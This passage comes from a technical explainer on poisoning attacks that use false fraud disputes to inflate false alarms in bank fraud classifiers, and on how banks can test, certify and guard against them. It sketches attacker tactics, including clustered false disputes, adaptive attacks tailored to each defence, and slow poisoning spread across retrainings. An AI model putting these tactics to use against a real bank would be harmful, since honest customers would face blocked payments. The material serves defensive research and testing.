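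Two features of the attacks are still worrying for banks. The poisoned records are clustered, which someone filing false disputes can easily arrange by buying the same item at the same shop many times. And at least one of the attacks divides the poison between the classes in inverse proportion to their size. If 1% of payments were fraudulent, 99% of the poisoned records would be labelled as fraud, and a 3% attack would add about 297 false frauds for every 100 real ones. Probably none of the five filters would work against that, though the bank would surely notice that its fraud rate had quadrupled.

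Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on Enron with one of these attacks, so SEVER's 7.34% error was measured against poison designed to pass other filters, not SEVER itself. Koh and colleagues suggest attacking SEVER directly to find out how robust it is.

### Keeping genuine fraud in the data

The simplest precaution is to filter each class separately. If a bank drops the worst-fitting 1% of 10,000 records, it could lose all 100 of its frauds, because the model often fits a rare class worst. With separate quotas of 1%, it would lose one fraud and 99 legitimate payments. But a quota that small would leave nearly all of the 25 false frauds in place, and one large enough to remove them would again risk removing records of the new scam. Separate quotas don't help in the gift-card example, where every record that trimming removed was already labelled as fraud.

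A small trusted set could help if it contained some of the scam. In that example the new scam accounts for a sixth of genuine frauds, so a random sample of ten verified frauds would miss it about 16% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 3% of the time. One or two examples might be too few, since the filter that uses the fifth-nearest trusted record needs at least five. A sample verified before the scam began would contain none, so the bank would have to keep adding recent frauds and keep out the attacker's disputes. Koh and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a small trusted set can stop an attacker without also rejecting genuine records that differ from it.

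Information about where a record came from may be more useful than another way of measuring its features. Koh and colleagues describe earlier work by Cretu and colleagues that used each record's arrival time, on the assumption that an attack shows up only in short periods. This method has a weakness when applied to fraud, because a new scam can also appear suddenly.

Account history looks more promising. Suppose the 20 gift-card frauds come from 20 different victims, and the 25 false disputes come from five accounts with five disputes each. Instead of deleting records, the bank could give the fraud labels from each account a combined weight of 1. The false disputes would then count as five frauds alongside 50 honest purchases, and the score for phone credit would fall from 33% to 9%. The score for gift cards would stay at 25%, so a threshold of 20% would catch the scam and let phone credit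 purchases through.

If a thief used a victim's card five times, the victim would also count only once, but the model would still learn from that kind of fraud. An attacker could get around the weighting by filing one dispute from each of 25 accounts, but would need five times as many accounts. The bank could also check whether a disputed purchase came from the customer's usual device and went to their usual address. Both are often true of a purchase that the customer made and then falsely disputed, but often not of one made with a stolen card. However, discarding every dispute that matched would also remove genuine reports from people whose relatives had used their card at home without permission.

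## How should a robust method be tested against availability attacks?

Researchers can test a robust training method by attacking it or by proving a limit on the damage. An attack shows that some amount of damage is possible, but a stronger attack might do more. A proof, called a certificate, shows that no attack within a stated poisoning budget can exceed a stated amount of damage, but the real worst case may be much milder. If the best known attack raises a classifier's FPR from 1% to 3%, and a certificate limits it to 12%, the worst case for that budget lies between 3% and 12%. Gupta and colleagues similarly calculate lower and upper limits for a single prediction, with the true value between them.

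### What the attacker can change

The tester should first list the features and labels that the attacker controls. If an attack changes the amount of a poisoned payment, the tester has to recalculate the features that the bank derives from that amount, such as the card's average weekly spending.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tested attacks on neural networks, XGBoost and a combination of models, using four public financial datasets. The attacks changed the inputs of models that were already trained, so the results concern evasion rather than poisoning, but the problem of invalid records is the same in both.

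One of the datasets contains loans from the company Lending Club. The monthly instalment on each loan follows from the amount, the monthly interest rate r and the term of t months:

instalment = amount · r(1 + r)^t ÷ ((1 + r)^t − 1)

An attack that changes these numbers independently of each other breaks the formula, so a lender could reject the record before the model scores it. The table shows the number of valid records whose predicted class changed under three versions of one attack on a neural network, averaged over three runs.

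| Version of the attack | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair it, and change only what the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

Against the loan model, an attack that respected the formula from the start changed more than 700 times as many predictions as the first version, which had made the model look almost safe. For online payments, limiting the attacker to features they could influence eliminated nearly all successful attacks, because the model relied largely on other features.

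These counts include changes in both directions, so they don't show how many honest customers would face false alarms. The loan model was also weak to begin with. Its PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.31, while a random ranking would score about 0.20 on this dataset.

Some datasets make it impossible to tell what an attacker controls. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked models trained on a public set of card payments in which 28 of the 30 features are anonymised mixtures of the originals. In their example, the attack delays a fraudulent payment by 2.2 seconds, lowers its amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and shifts each of the 28 mixtures by 2.2. A fraudster could easily delay the payment and lower the amount, but nobody can tell what purchase, if any, would produce the other 28 values.

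The attacker can change much less in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026), a study of neural networks that detect money laundering by classifying transfers within a network of accounts. This is again an evasion attack. The attacker knows the whole model and can redirect illicit transfers to other criminal accounts, but can't change their sender, amount or time, or alter honest customers' transfers. Redirecting half of the illicit transfers lowered PR-AUC by up to a fifth, while redirecting 5% or fewer lowered it by less than 5%.

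A poisoning test could let the attacker make purchases and file disputes, while a simulated bank calculates the remaining features and assigns the labels. An attack that directly edits the training table tests what an insider could do.

### Counting the budget

A tiny share of all records can be a large share of those labelled as fraud. For example, 80% of the card payments that Fok and colleagues used would give a training set with 394 frauds. An attacker who added 98 false fraud labels, affecting 0.04% of the records, could make a fifth of the fraud labels false. A test should therefore report the attacker's budget as a number of records, a share of all records and a share of the records labelled as fraud, along with the number of accounts needed to file the disputes. Heijmans and colleagues similarly give their budget as a share of the illicit transfers alone.

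The tester should first set aside the test payments, with correct labels, then poison only the training records, and do any class balancing last. Fok and colleagues balance their data with SMOTE, which creates extra frauds by interpolating between recorded ones. A bank would run SMOTE on whatever labels it had, so it would multiply the attacker's false frauds along with the real ones. A tester who balances the data before poisoning it would miss this effect.

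### Public fraud datasets

*FraudBench* covers four of the main public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Content | Main problem for a poisoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle card data | 284,807 | 0.17% | Real European card payments | Covers two days in 2013, and most features are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | Online payments | Many internal features with no clear meaning |
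| Lending Club | 1,340,968 | 20% | Loans | Records default, not fraud |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Simulated card payments | Simulated customers may be too predictable |

Heijmans and colleagues use IBM's simulated transfers, which concern money laundering. None of these datasets seems to record who supplied each label or when it arrived, so a tester has to invent the disputes, the delays and the investigators' decisions. One advantage of simulated data is that the tester knows every true label. The Sparkov generator is also public, so a tester could use it to simulate a longer period.

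The Kaggle card data have too few frauds for precise results. Zeng, Bi and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset to save computing time and tested on a fifth of that, so their card test set had only about ten frauds. The neural network's PR-AUC on clean card data was 0.683, with a standard deviation of 0.189 over three runs. They attribute this to the very small number of frauds and acknowledge that three runs may be too few.

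With ten test frauds and a true recall of 80%, chance alone gives the measured recall a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing this to two points would take about 400 test frauds, most of the 492 in the full dataset. The FPR can be measured much more precisely, because the same test set contains nearly 5,700 legitimate payments. At a fixed threshold, an FPR of 1% would have a standard error of only about 0.1 points.

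### Splitting by time and retraining

Zeng, Bi and colleagues split their records at random into training and test sets. This is a poor way to test poisoning, because the model can learn from payments made after the ones it has to classify. A bank always trains on past payments, and new kinds of fraud can make later ones harder to classify. Heijmans and colleagues split the IBM data by time.

*FraudBench*, Maniscalchi's 2022–23 master's thesis from Milan, shows how to do this with real transfers. It shares only its name with the 2026 benchmark. It uses 18 weeks of transfers from an Italian banking group, the first six for training and the other twelve for testing. Each week a simulated attacker submits fraudulent transfers, choosing their type at random, in rotation or to hurt the best current detector. The attacker is trying to get fraud accepted, but a tester could use the same weekly schedule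 for false disputes.

A realistic schedule for testing an availability attack might start with a model trained on payments from January to March. In April the attacker buys ordinary goods from many accounts, then disputes the purchases in May and June. The bank trains its next model at the end of June, and the tester measures that model's false alarms on July's payments. The cycle then repeats. If the classifier blocks payments automatically, the tester removes the blocked payments from later training sets, because the bank would never learn their true labels.

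The attack should run for many rounds, because in the slow-poisoning experiment described earlier nearly all the damage came after the tenth round. The tester should then stop the attack, delete the false records and keep retraining, to see how long the false alarms last.

Running the whole schedule a second time with the same purchases but correct labels would also help. The attacker's purchases change the data even if nobody disputes them, so only this comparison isolates the effect of the false labels. The Milan experiments on stolen money lacked such a control.

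### Attacks designed to beat the defence

An adaptive attack is one that someone designs with knowledge of the defence it has to overcome, like Koh and colleagues' attacks on outlier filters. Each of the defences described so far suggests an adaptive attack of its own:

| Defence | An adaptive attack to try |
|---|---|
| Trimming | Dispute goods that few honest customers buy, so the model fits the false labels well |
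| Distance from trusted frauds | Dispute the ordinary purchases that look most like known frauds |
| Label-flip penalty with a limit of G | File more than G false disputes, all on one kind of purchase |
| One combined weight per account | File one dispute from each of many accounts |
| Resetting the threshold | Put false labels among the records the bank uses to set it |

The attack also has to work on the type of model under test. A gradient-based attack can't run on XGBoost, so it leaves the score unchanged, and Zeng, Bi and colleagues rightly don't count this as robustness. They used two other attacks on XGBoost instead. On the card data, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump may have changed the records more, but a researcher who ran only Square Attack would have thought the model fairly safe.

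*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) likewise notes that the success of many poisoning attacks depends greatly on how researchers set up the test. It also warns that stronger adaptive attacks may appear later.

Heijmans and colleagues trained their model against simulated attacks and then ran a new attack on the finished model. After training against attackers who redirect 20% of illicit transfers, the model lost about as much performance when attackers redirected 50% as an undefended model lost under random redirection. However, they used the same attack algorithm for training and testing, and a different one might do more damage.

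Their comparison with random redirection is worth copying. The random attacker works under the same restrictions and keeps the most damaging of 50 attempts, so the gap between the two attacks reflects the choice of transfers. In a poisoning test, the baseline would be the same number of false disputes on randomly chosen purchases. Surviving only this baseline is weak evidence that a defence is robust. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) found that copying clean records with the opposite label was too weak an attack to reveal the possible damage.

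The defence also needs to be compared with baselines such as ordinary training, ordinary training with a new threshold, and ordinary training after randomly removing as many records as the defence removes.

### Measuring false alarms and missed fraud

Precision can fall without any extra false alarms. Before their attack, Fok and colleagues' logistic regression had 99% accuracy, 92% recall and 17% precision. Their test set contained about 98 frauds, so the model caught about 90 of them and raised around 440 false alarms. The attack altered only fraudulent payments, and recall fell to 56%. The model now caught only about 55 frauds, so precision fell to 11% even though false alarms stayed at about 440. Accuracy was still 99%. Readers given only accuracy and precision could easily think that false alarms had surged.

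A test of an availability attack should therefore report the FPR directly and in more than one way. The invented results below are for 100,000 payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, with scores that follow bell curves. The "old threshold" is the one that gave each model an FPR of 1% when it was trained on clean data.

| Training | FPR at 80% recall | Recall at 1% FPR | Alerts at the old threshold | Cost at the old threshold | Cost after resetting to 1% FPR |
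|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean data | 1.0% | 80% | 1,790 | €29,900 | €29,900 |
| Ordinary, poisoned data | 2.5% | 68% | 5,030 | €55,800 | €41,700 |
| Robust, clean data | 1.4% | 77% | 1,760 | €33,400 | €33,400 |
| Robust, poisoned data | 1.5% | 75% | 2,070 | €34,900 | €34,900 |

The first two measures don't depend on the threshold, so they show whether the attack damaged the ranking of payments. Alerts at the old threshold show what investigators and customers would experience on the day the bank released the poisoned model. The last column shows what effect of the attack remains after the bank resets the threshold on clean records.

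If each false alarm costs €10 and each missed fraud costs €100, robust training costs €3,500 more when nobody is attacking. Under attack, it saves about €20,900 if the bank would otherwise keep the old threshold, but only about €6,800 if the bank would otherwise reset it. To break even, the bank would have to expect an attack about 14% of the time in the first case and about 34% in the second. A study that leaves out the reset would therefore greatly overstate the value of robust training.

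The financial costs of false alarms and missed fraud are hard to estimate. Maniscalchi counts each false alarm as the cost of a manual check and each missed fraud as its full amount, assuming that the bank refunds the victim. This leaves out the business lost when customers stop using a card after the bank declines a legitimate payment, which could be the largest cost in an availability attack.

The tester should repeat every experiment with different random seeds for both the training and the attack. In their money-laundering tests, Heijmans and colleagues vary only the attack seed and train a single model of each kind per dataset, so their error bands leave out the variation between training runs. They do report the effect of adversarial training on clean data, where it changed PR-AUC by at most 1.3 points and sometimes improved it.

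### A certificate for filtered data

Steinhardt and colleagues derived a limit on the damage that any attack can do to a classifier trained on filtered data. The bank removes records outside a permitted set F, such as those too far from their class centre, and trains on the rest. The attacker knows all this and adds up to ε · n records to the n clean ones. The limit on the average loss for new records is approximately

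the minimum over θ of [ (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) over the clean records + ε · the maximum of ℓ(θ; x, y) over records in F ]

The reasoning is the same as for Suya and colleagues' limit, described earlier, except that the filter now sets the maximum loss on a poisoned record. Suya and colleagues use the clean model for θ, but every θ gives a valid limit, so Steinhardt and colleagues search for the model that gives the lowest one.

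The search alternates between finding the worst permitted record for the current model and adjusting the model to reduce its loss. The records it finds also form an attack, so one calculation gives both a limit on the damage and an example of real damage.

They tested SVMs on handwritten 1s and 7s and on the Dogfish photographs. What mattered most was whether the attacker could influence the filter. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the error rates were:

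| Class centres for the filter come from | 1s and 7s | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | At most 7% certified, at most 4% in any attack tried | At most 10% certified, at most 4% in any attack tried |
| Poisoned data | 40% in an attack | 22% in an attack |

The 7% certificate covers only a filter that the attacker can't influence, so the 40% doesn't contradict it. When the centres are estimated from poisoned data, the attacker can move them, as in the earlier example with 100 false frauds. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both datasets were safe with 5% poison or less. But even a filter that the attacker can't influence isn't always enough. On film reviews, such a filter let through an attack that raised the error from 12% to 23% with only 3% poison.

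The certificate is approximate, and both of its assumptions are doubtful for a bank. The first is that future records resemble the training data, but fraud changes. The second is that the filter removes nothing important from the clean records, but it may remove the first reports of a new scam. The calculation also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences during design, not for guaranteeing the performance of a model in use. The loss must also be convex, which rules out neural networks and the boosted trees that many banks prefer.

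### Why certified accuracy says little about false alarms

Suppose a bank had a certificate that no permitted attack could push its error rate above 7%. If a share π of payments is fraudulent,

error = π · (1 − recall) + (1 − π) · FPR

so the certificate guarantees only that

FPR ≤ error ÷ (1 − π) and recall ≥ 1 − error ÷ π

With 1% fraud, the FPR could be as high as 7.1%, seven times the working model's rate in the first example. The lower bound on recall is below zero, so a model could miss every fraud and still meet the certificate. A model that flags nothing has an error of only 1%. Guaranteeing 80% recall would require a certified error of 0.2% or less.

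Limits on the average loss have the same weakness, because legitimate payments dominate the average. A bank needs separate limits for legitimate payments and for frauds. Certificates that cover one prediction at a time can supply them.

### Voting by separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to certify individual predictions. The bank splits its training data into k partitions, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new payment. A hash function, a fixed rule that depends only on the record itself, assigns each record to a partition. Adding one false record therefore changes only one partition and at most one vote.

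Suppose nine models vote on a payment, seven for legitimate and two for fraud. Two false records could change two votes at most, leaving legitimate ahead by five to four. Three could reverse the result. In general, the prediction is safe against

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2

added or deleted records, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Changing a label counts as deleting one record and adding another, unless the hash ignores labels.

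Counting the certified legitimate payments gives an upper limit on the FPR. In an invented test of the nine models on 99,000 legitimate payments, 90,000 get no fraud votes, 5,000 get one, 2,000 get two, 700 get three, 400 get four and 900 get five or more.

| False records added | Legitimate payments that could be flagged | Limit on the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1,300 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
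| 3 | 4,000 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 9,000 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 99,000 | 100% |

The proof assumes that a single false record can make a model vote for fraud on any payment, which is very pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of records. It also lets the attacker choose different false records for each payment, whereas in a real availability attack one set must cause all the damage. Collective certificates account for this, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) mentions Hash Bagging, a method designed to improve them.

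The bank could make false alarms harder to cause by requiring seven fraud votes instead of five to flag a payment. An honest payment with two fraud votes would then be safe against four false records instead of two. But changing one vote would be enough to get a fraud with exactly seven fraud votes accepted.

More models allow larger guarantees, up to a maximum of k/2 records, but each model then has less data to learn from. These are Levine and Feizi's results for three sets of images:

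| Data | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or deleted records that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
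| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A model can learn to recognize digits from a few dozen examples, so the combined vote of thousands of models is still accurate. On the photographs and traffic signs, adding models made each one so much less accurate that the guarantee shrank.

Rare fraud would make this worse. At the volume in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, withstanding 1,200 false fraud labels would take at least 2,400 models, even if every vote were unanimous. Each would learn from about 2,250 payments, including four or five frauds. If a model needed 50 frauds to work properly, the bank could train 216 models, and the guarantee could cover at most 108 false records. A better voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is right, this kind of voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence,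 provided each model can learn from as few examples as possible.

Levine and Feizi's other version seems better suited to false disputes. It assumes the attacker changes only labels, so every model can learn features from all the records without their labels, and only the labels are divided among the partitions. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89% accurate on the photographs, and its classification of half of them withstood 392 label flips. At a bank, this method would limit the effect of the false disputes but not of the purchases. Nobody seems to have tried it on payments.

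Voting alone doesn't improve a classifier. In Maniscalchi's hardest scenario, a majority vote over detectors trained in different ways lost about €20.5 million, compared with €5.1 million for a method that gave more weight to the detectors that had recently performed best. That vote had no certificate, because its detectors shared training data, so one false record could affect many of them.

### Gradient training and decision trees

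*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single model by calculating, at each training step, the smallest and largest change that the permitted poisoning could make to each parameter. By the end of training, every parameter has a range, and the ranges together contain every model the attacker could have produced. If all of those models classify a payment correctly, the prediction is "certified correct". As with voting, a bank could count the legitimate payments certified correct to put an upper limit on the FPR. An earlier paper on the method, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), covers attackers who change a limited number of records and labels in any way they like. Neither version requires the bank to change how it trains the model.

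However, the ranges can become very wide. In a small test, Sosnin and colleagues trained an SVM with 10 parameters on 128 points and allowed the attacker to flip one label, so they could try every possible flip and compare the results with the certificate. A fast method took about two seconds and produced ranges with a total width of 339.7. An exact method took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.3. For every parameter, some real flip reached each end of the exact range. The certificate was still slightly too cautious, because it allowed combinations of parameter values that no single flip could produce. A bank with millions of payments would have to rely on the fast method.

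This approach doesn't cover decision trees, whose training chooses yes-or-no tests instead of adjusting parameters in small steps. Voting can use trees, as long as training on the same records always gives the same tree. A direct certificate for one tree is harder because it has to cover every tree that the permitted labels could produce, or every possible sequence of trees with boosting. Suppose a group in a tree contains 40 honest payments and 4 frauds, and the bank flags any group with a fraud score of at least 80%. If the groups stayed fixed, an attacker would need to add 156 false frauds to get this one flagged. But false labels can also change the tests that training chooses, and a new test might put a few of the honest payments in a small group with most of the false frauds.

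## What can a bank do besides changing the training method?

A bank that trains its classifier in the ordinary way can still limit which labels enter the training set, check each new model before release, and go back to an old model if false alarms rise.

| Control | What it works best against | Main cost | How a slow attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of where each label came from | Edits by insiders, and disputes from linked accounts | Linking records from several systems | Use accounts with no visible connection |
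| Limits on one account's or merchant's influence | Many disputes from a few accounts | The model learns less from shops with a real fraud problem | File a few disputes from each of many accounts |
| Waiting for labels to settle | Disputes that a merchant later wins | The model learns about new fraud weeks later | Start earlier, and dispute purchases that merchants rarely contest |
| Protected test set | False labels in both the training and test data | Verifying payments by hand | Target purchases that the set doesn't contain |
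| Running the new model beside the old one | Sudden changes in which payments the model flags | A delay, and two scores for every payment | Change little at each retraining |
| Limit on the change in alert rate | False-alarm surges | Holds up some genuine improvements | Stay below the limit every time |
| Return to an earlier model | Damage that appears only after release | The older model misses newer fraud | Poison several versions before anyone notices |

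### Controls on the labels

The bank can record who supplied each label, when, and on what evidence. It can also keep a copy of the exact data used to train each model. If a batch of disputes later turns out to be false, staff can find every model trained on it and retrain those models without it.

InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning*, an article for software developers, recommends checksums, digital signatures and tools that keep every version of a dataset. These would expose an employee who edits a stored label, but not a false dispute, because nobody has altered the dispute since it arrived.

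InfoQ also suggests IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, free software that includes several detectors for poisoned data, but describes it as mainly a research tool. The detector in its example looks for suspicious clusters in a neural network's activations. A bank that uses boosted trees would need a different detector, because those models have no such activations.

An influence limit reduces the weight of each label from a source that supplies many of them. If an account has filed k disputes and the limit is c, each dispute counts in training with

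weight = min(1, c ÷ k)

Setting c to 1 gives the weighting suggested earlier. A limit for merchants would have to be looser. A shop whose customers' card details have been stolen might have 60 genuine frauds in a month, and under a limit of 20, each would count as only a third of a fraud. The period also matters, because an attacker with 100 accounts can supply 1,200 full-weight labels in a year if the account limit resets every month, but would need 1,200 accounts if the limit covered the whole year.

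Waiting for labels to settle, as Stripe did with its 60-day buffer, gives merchants time to contest false disputes. This helps only if the bank corrects the label when a merchant wins, and it doesn't correct labels from false disputes that nobody contests. A bank that can't wait for every label to settle could give recent labels less weight in training.

### Controls on the release

A bank can keep a protected test set of payments that it has verified and never trains on. Few staff should be able to change it. InfoQ calls this a golden dataset and also recommends canary samples, which are made-up records with a known correct answer. For example, a bank might include a regular customer's weekly grocery purchase and hold back any model that flags it as fraud.

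With 10,000 verified honest payments, a rise in the FPR from 1% to 2% would be unmistakable. But if verifying each payment takes five minutes, verifying all of them would take more than 800 hours. Old, undisputed payments by long-standing customers would be easier to collect, but they would be of little use for measuring false alarms among new customers.

The bank can also run the new model beside the old one for a few days, scoring the same live payments with both but acting only on the old model's scores. It can compare how many alerts each model raises without waiting for disputes to provide labels. Because both models score the same payments, a busy shopping week is less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

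A bank can turn this comparison into a rule, such as holding back any model that raises or lowers the number of alerts by more than 20%. A fall in alerts could point to an integrity attack. In the earlier example, with 2,475 frauds labelled as legitimate, alerts would drop by about 31%.

The limit misses attacks that damage the ranking while barely changing the number of alerts. In the earlier example with basket sizes, missed fraud rose from 62 to 668 a day while alerts fell by only about 4%. Testing the model on the verified frauds in the protected test set would reveal this damage. The limit can also miss a surge that affects one small group of customers, unless the bank sets a separate limit for each kind of purchase. But with 200 kinds, if each limit is broken by chance 1% of the time, the bank would get about two false warnings at every release.

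### A surge caught before release

Take the bank from the earlier worked example, whose current model flags about 16,100 of a million payments a day. Before the next retraining, an attacker gets 25 ordinary purchases labelled as fraud.

The bank runs the old and new models side by side for a day. The new one would have flagged about 32,500 payments, twice as many as the old one. This exceeds the 20% limit, so the bank does not release the new model.

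Staff look at the 16,400 or so payments that only the new model flags. About 49 of these, or 0.3%, are fraudulent. If staff call 100 of the cardholders, they have roughly a three in four chance of finding no fraud. 100 calls about the old model's alerts would find about 62 frauds.

They list the fraud labels added since the last retraining and find that 25 came from five accounts. They remove those labels and retrain, and the number of alerts returns to about 16,100. The old model has stayed in service throughout, so the attack has only taken up some staff time and delayed the new model by a few days.

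A patient attacker could get nearly the same result by adding six false frauds before each of four retrainings. The figures in the table apply if the earlier false records stay in the training data and nothing else changes.

| Model | False frauds in the data | Alerts a day | Change from previous model | Change from clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 16,100 | | |
| First release | 6 | 19,000 | +18% | +18% |
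| Second release | 12 | 22,700 | +19% | +41% |
| Third release | 18 | 26,900 | +19% | +67% |
| Fourth release | 24 | 31,700 | +18% | +97% |

No single release breaks the 20% limit, but together they almost double the number of alerts. A second limit, for example 30% measured against a fixed older model, would stop the second release. But because fraud changes, the bank eventually has to replace that older model, and each replacement lets the attacker start again. Zeng and colleagues' list of open problems in financial AI includes manipulation that persists across updates and the robustness of the signals banks monitor.

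### A surge hidden by contaminated test data

Another bank splits its recent records at random into a training half and a test half. Each half contains 9,900 honest payments, including 50 for phone credit, and 100 real frauds. An attacker has also bought phone credit 50 times and disputed every purchase, so each half contains another 25 phone credit payments falsely labelled as fraud. The new model gives phone credit a fraud score of 33%, because 25 of the 75 phone credit payments in the training half are labelled as fraud. The bank flags any payment that scores above 20%.

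Apart from phone credit, the old and new models make the same decisions. Both catch 90 of the 100 real frauds in the test half and wrongly flag 99 legitimate payments.

| Measure | Old model, recorded labels | New model, recorded labels | Old model, true labels | New model, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 72% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 48% | 44% | 48% | 34% |

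Judged by the recorded labels, the new model appears to detect a scam that the old one missed. It raises the number of alerts by 40%, which would exceed a 20% limit, but staff could use the test results to justify approving it anyway. The bank's records label 25 of the 75 extra alerts as fraud. At the earlier costs of €10 for a false alarm and €100 for a missed fraud, the extra alerts would appear to cost €500 and save €2,500.

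The new model catches no additional fraud. At a million payments a day, it would stop another 5,000 or so honest customers from buying phone credit.

A protected test set with enough verified phone credit purchases would have revealed the problem. Calling a few of the buyers whose purchases were flagged might have revealed it too. If a third of the flagged purchases really were fraudulent, the chance of calling 20 buyers and finding no fraud would be about 0.03%. But the attacker's accounts might still be buying phone credit, and whoever answered for them would claim not to recognise the purchase. Calling long-standing customers, and only once per account, would be safer.

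### Going back to an earlier model

If a surge gets past these checks, the quickest remedy is to restore the previous model. To do this, the bank needs the old model, its threshold and the program that calculates its features. If the bank has since changed how it calculates a card's average weekly spending, for example, it can't simply feed the new figure to the old model.

Going back one version may not be enough. After the four slow releases in the table, it would remove the effect of only the last six false frauds, and alerts would still be 67% above the clean level. Going back four versions would restore the old number of alerts, but that model might not have been trained on months of new fraud. The false records also stay in the data, so the surge would return at the next retraining unless staff found and removed them first.

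An attacker can also cause a surge of false alarms without poisoning the model. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Its entry *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes an attacker who floods a detector with inputs that trigger alerts, so that analysts waste time reviewing them. Going back to an earlier model would probably not help against this attack. A bank can tell the two attacks apart by running a saved earlier model on the same payments. If that model's alerts have risen as well, the cause is more likely to be in the payments than in the latest retraining.

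### What laws and official guidance require

Two of the four texts below are binding, and none of them specifically requires a bank to test a fraud classifier against poisoning.

| Text | Binding? | Does it cover payment-fraud classifiers? | Does it mention data poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Probably not | Yes |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Yes | Yes, as part of a bank's IT | No |
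| US guidance on model risk | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | It applies to AI systems in general | Yes |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a defence. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the technical solutions for high-risk systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. Providers must also state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. This problem is similar to the missing labels for blocked payments. The article doesn't specify which tests to use, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

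These duties probably don't apply to a payment-fraud classifier. Point 5(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers assessing people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would apply the exception only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use. Their typical example is a tool that spots forged identity documents or income statements in credit applications. A classifier that scores card payments doesn't judge whether someone can repay a loan, so it would probably fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception.

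Under the draft, a fraud detector stays outside the category even if a lender uses its output in a credit assessment. False alarms from a poisoned detector could therefore count against a loan applicant even though only the lender's credit-scoring system, and not the detector, would have to meet Article 15. Money-laundering detectors don't qualify for the exception, but the European Commission also considers them out of scope unless they assess creditworthiness.

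Public authorities are treated more strictly than banks. The European Commission classifies a tool that flags signs of fraud in sickness benefit applications as high-risk, even though a person reviews every flag, because a flag can delay or stop the benefit. A bank's false alarm can also leave someone without money they need, so the severity of the harm doesn't fully explain the difference. The rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

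The Digital Operational Resilience Act has covered IT in general at EU banks and payment firms since January 2025. These firms must test and approve changes to their systems before putting them into use, keep backups, and test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year, with lighter rules for the smallest firms. Supervisors also select some institutions that must undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. A bank could include false disputes in these simulated attacks, but the Act doesn't require it.

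On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the main US guidance that had applied since 2011. It covers statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic systems, so it applies to fraud classifiers but not to a bank's fixed blocking rules. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

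Several recommendations in the Federal Reserve's guidance would help against poisoning. They include testing models on data from a later period, examining data quality, and comparing predictions with what actually happened. If performance moves outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, they should consider limiting its use or watching it more closely. Either approach would suit a rushed update during a wave of card testing. The guidance also applies to models from outside vendors, though the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not share its data.

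Banks won't face supervisory criticism just for ignoring the guidance, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. According to *Model Risk Management*, a summary by the consultancy KPMG, the regulators also plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI models.

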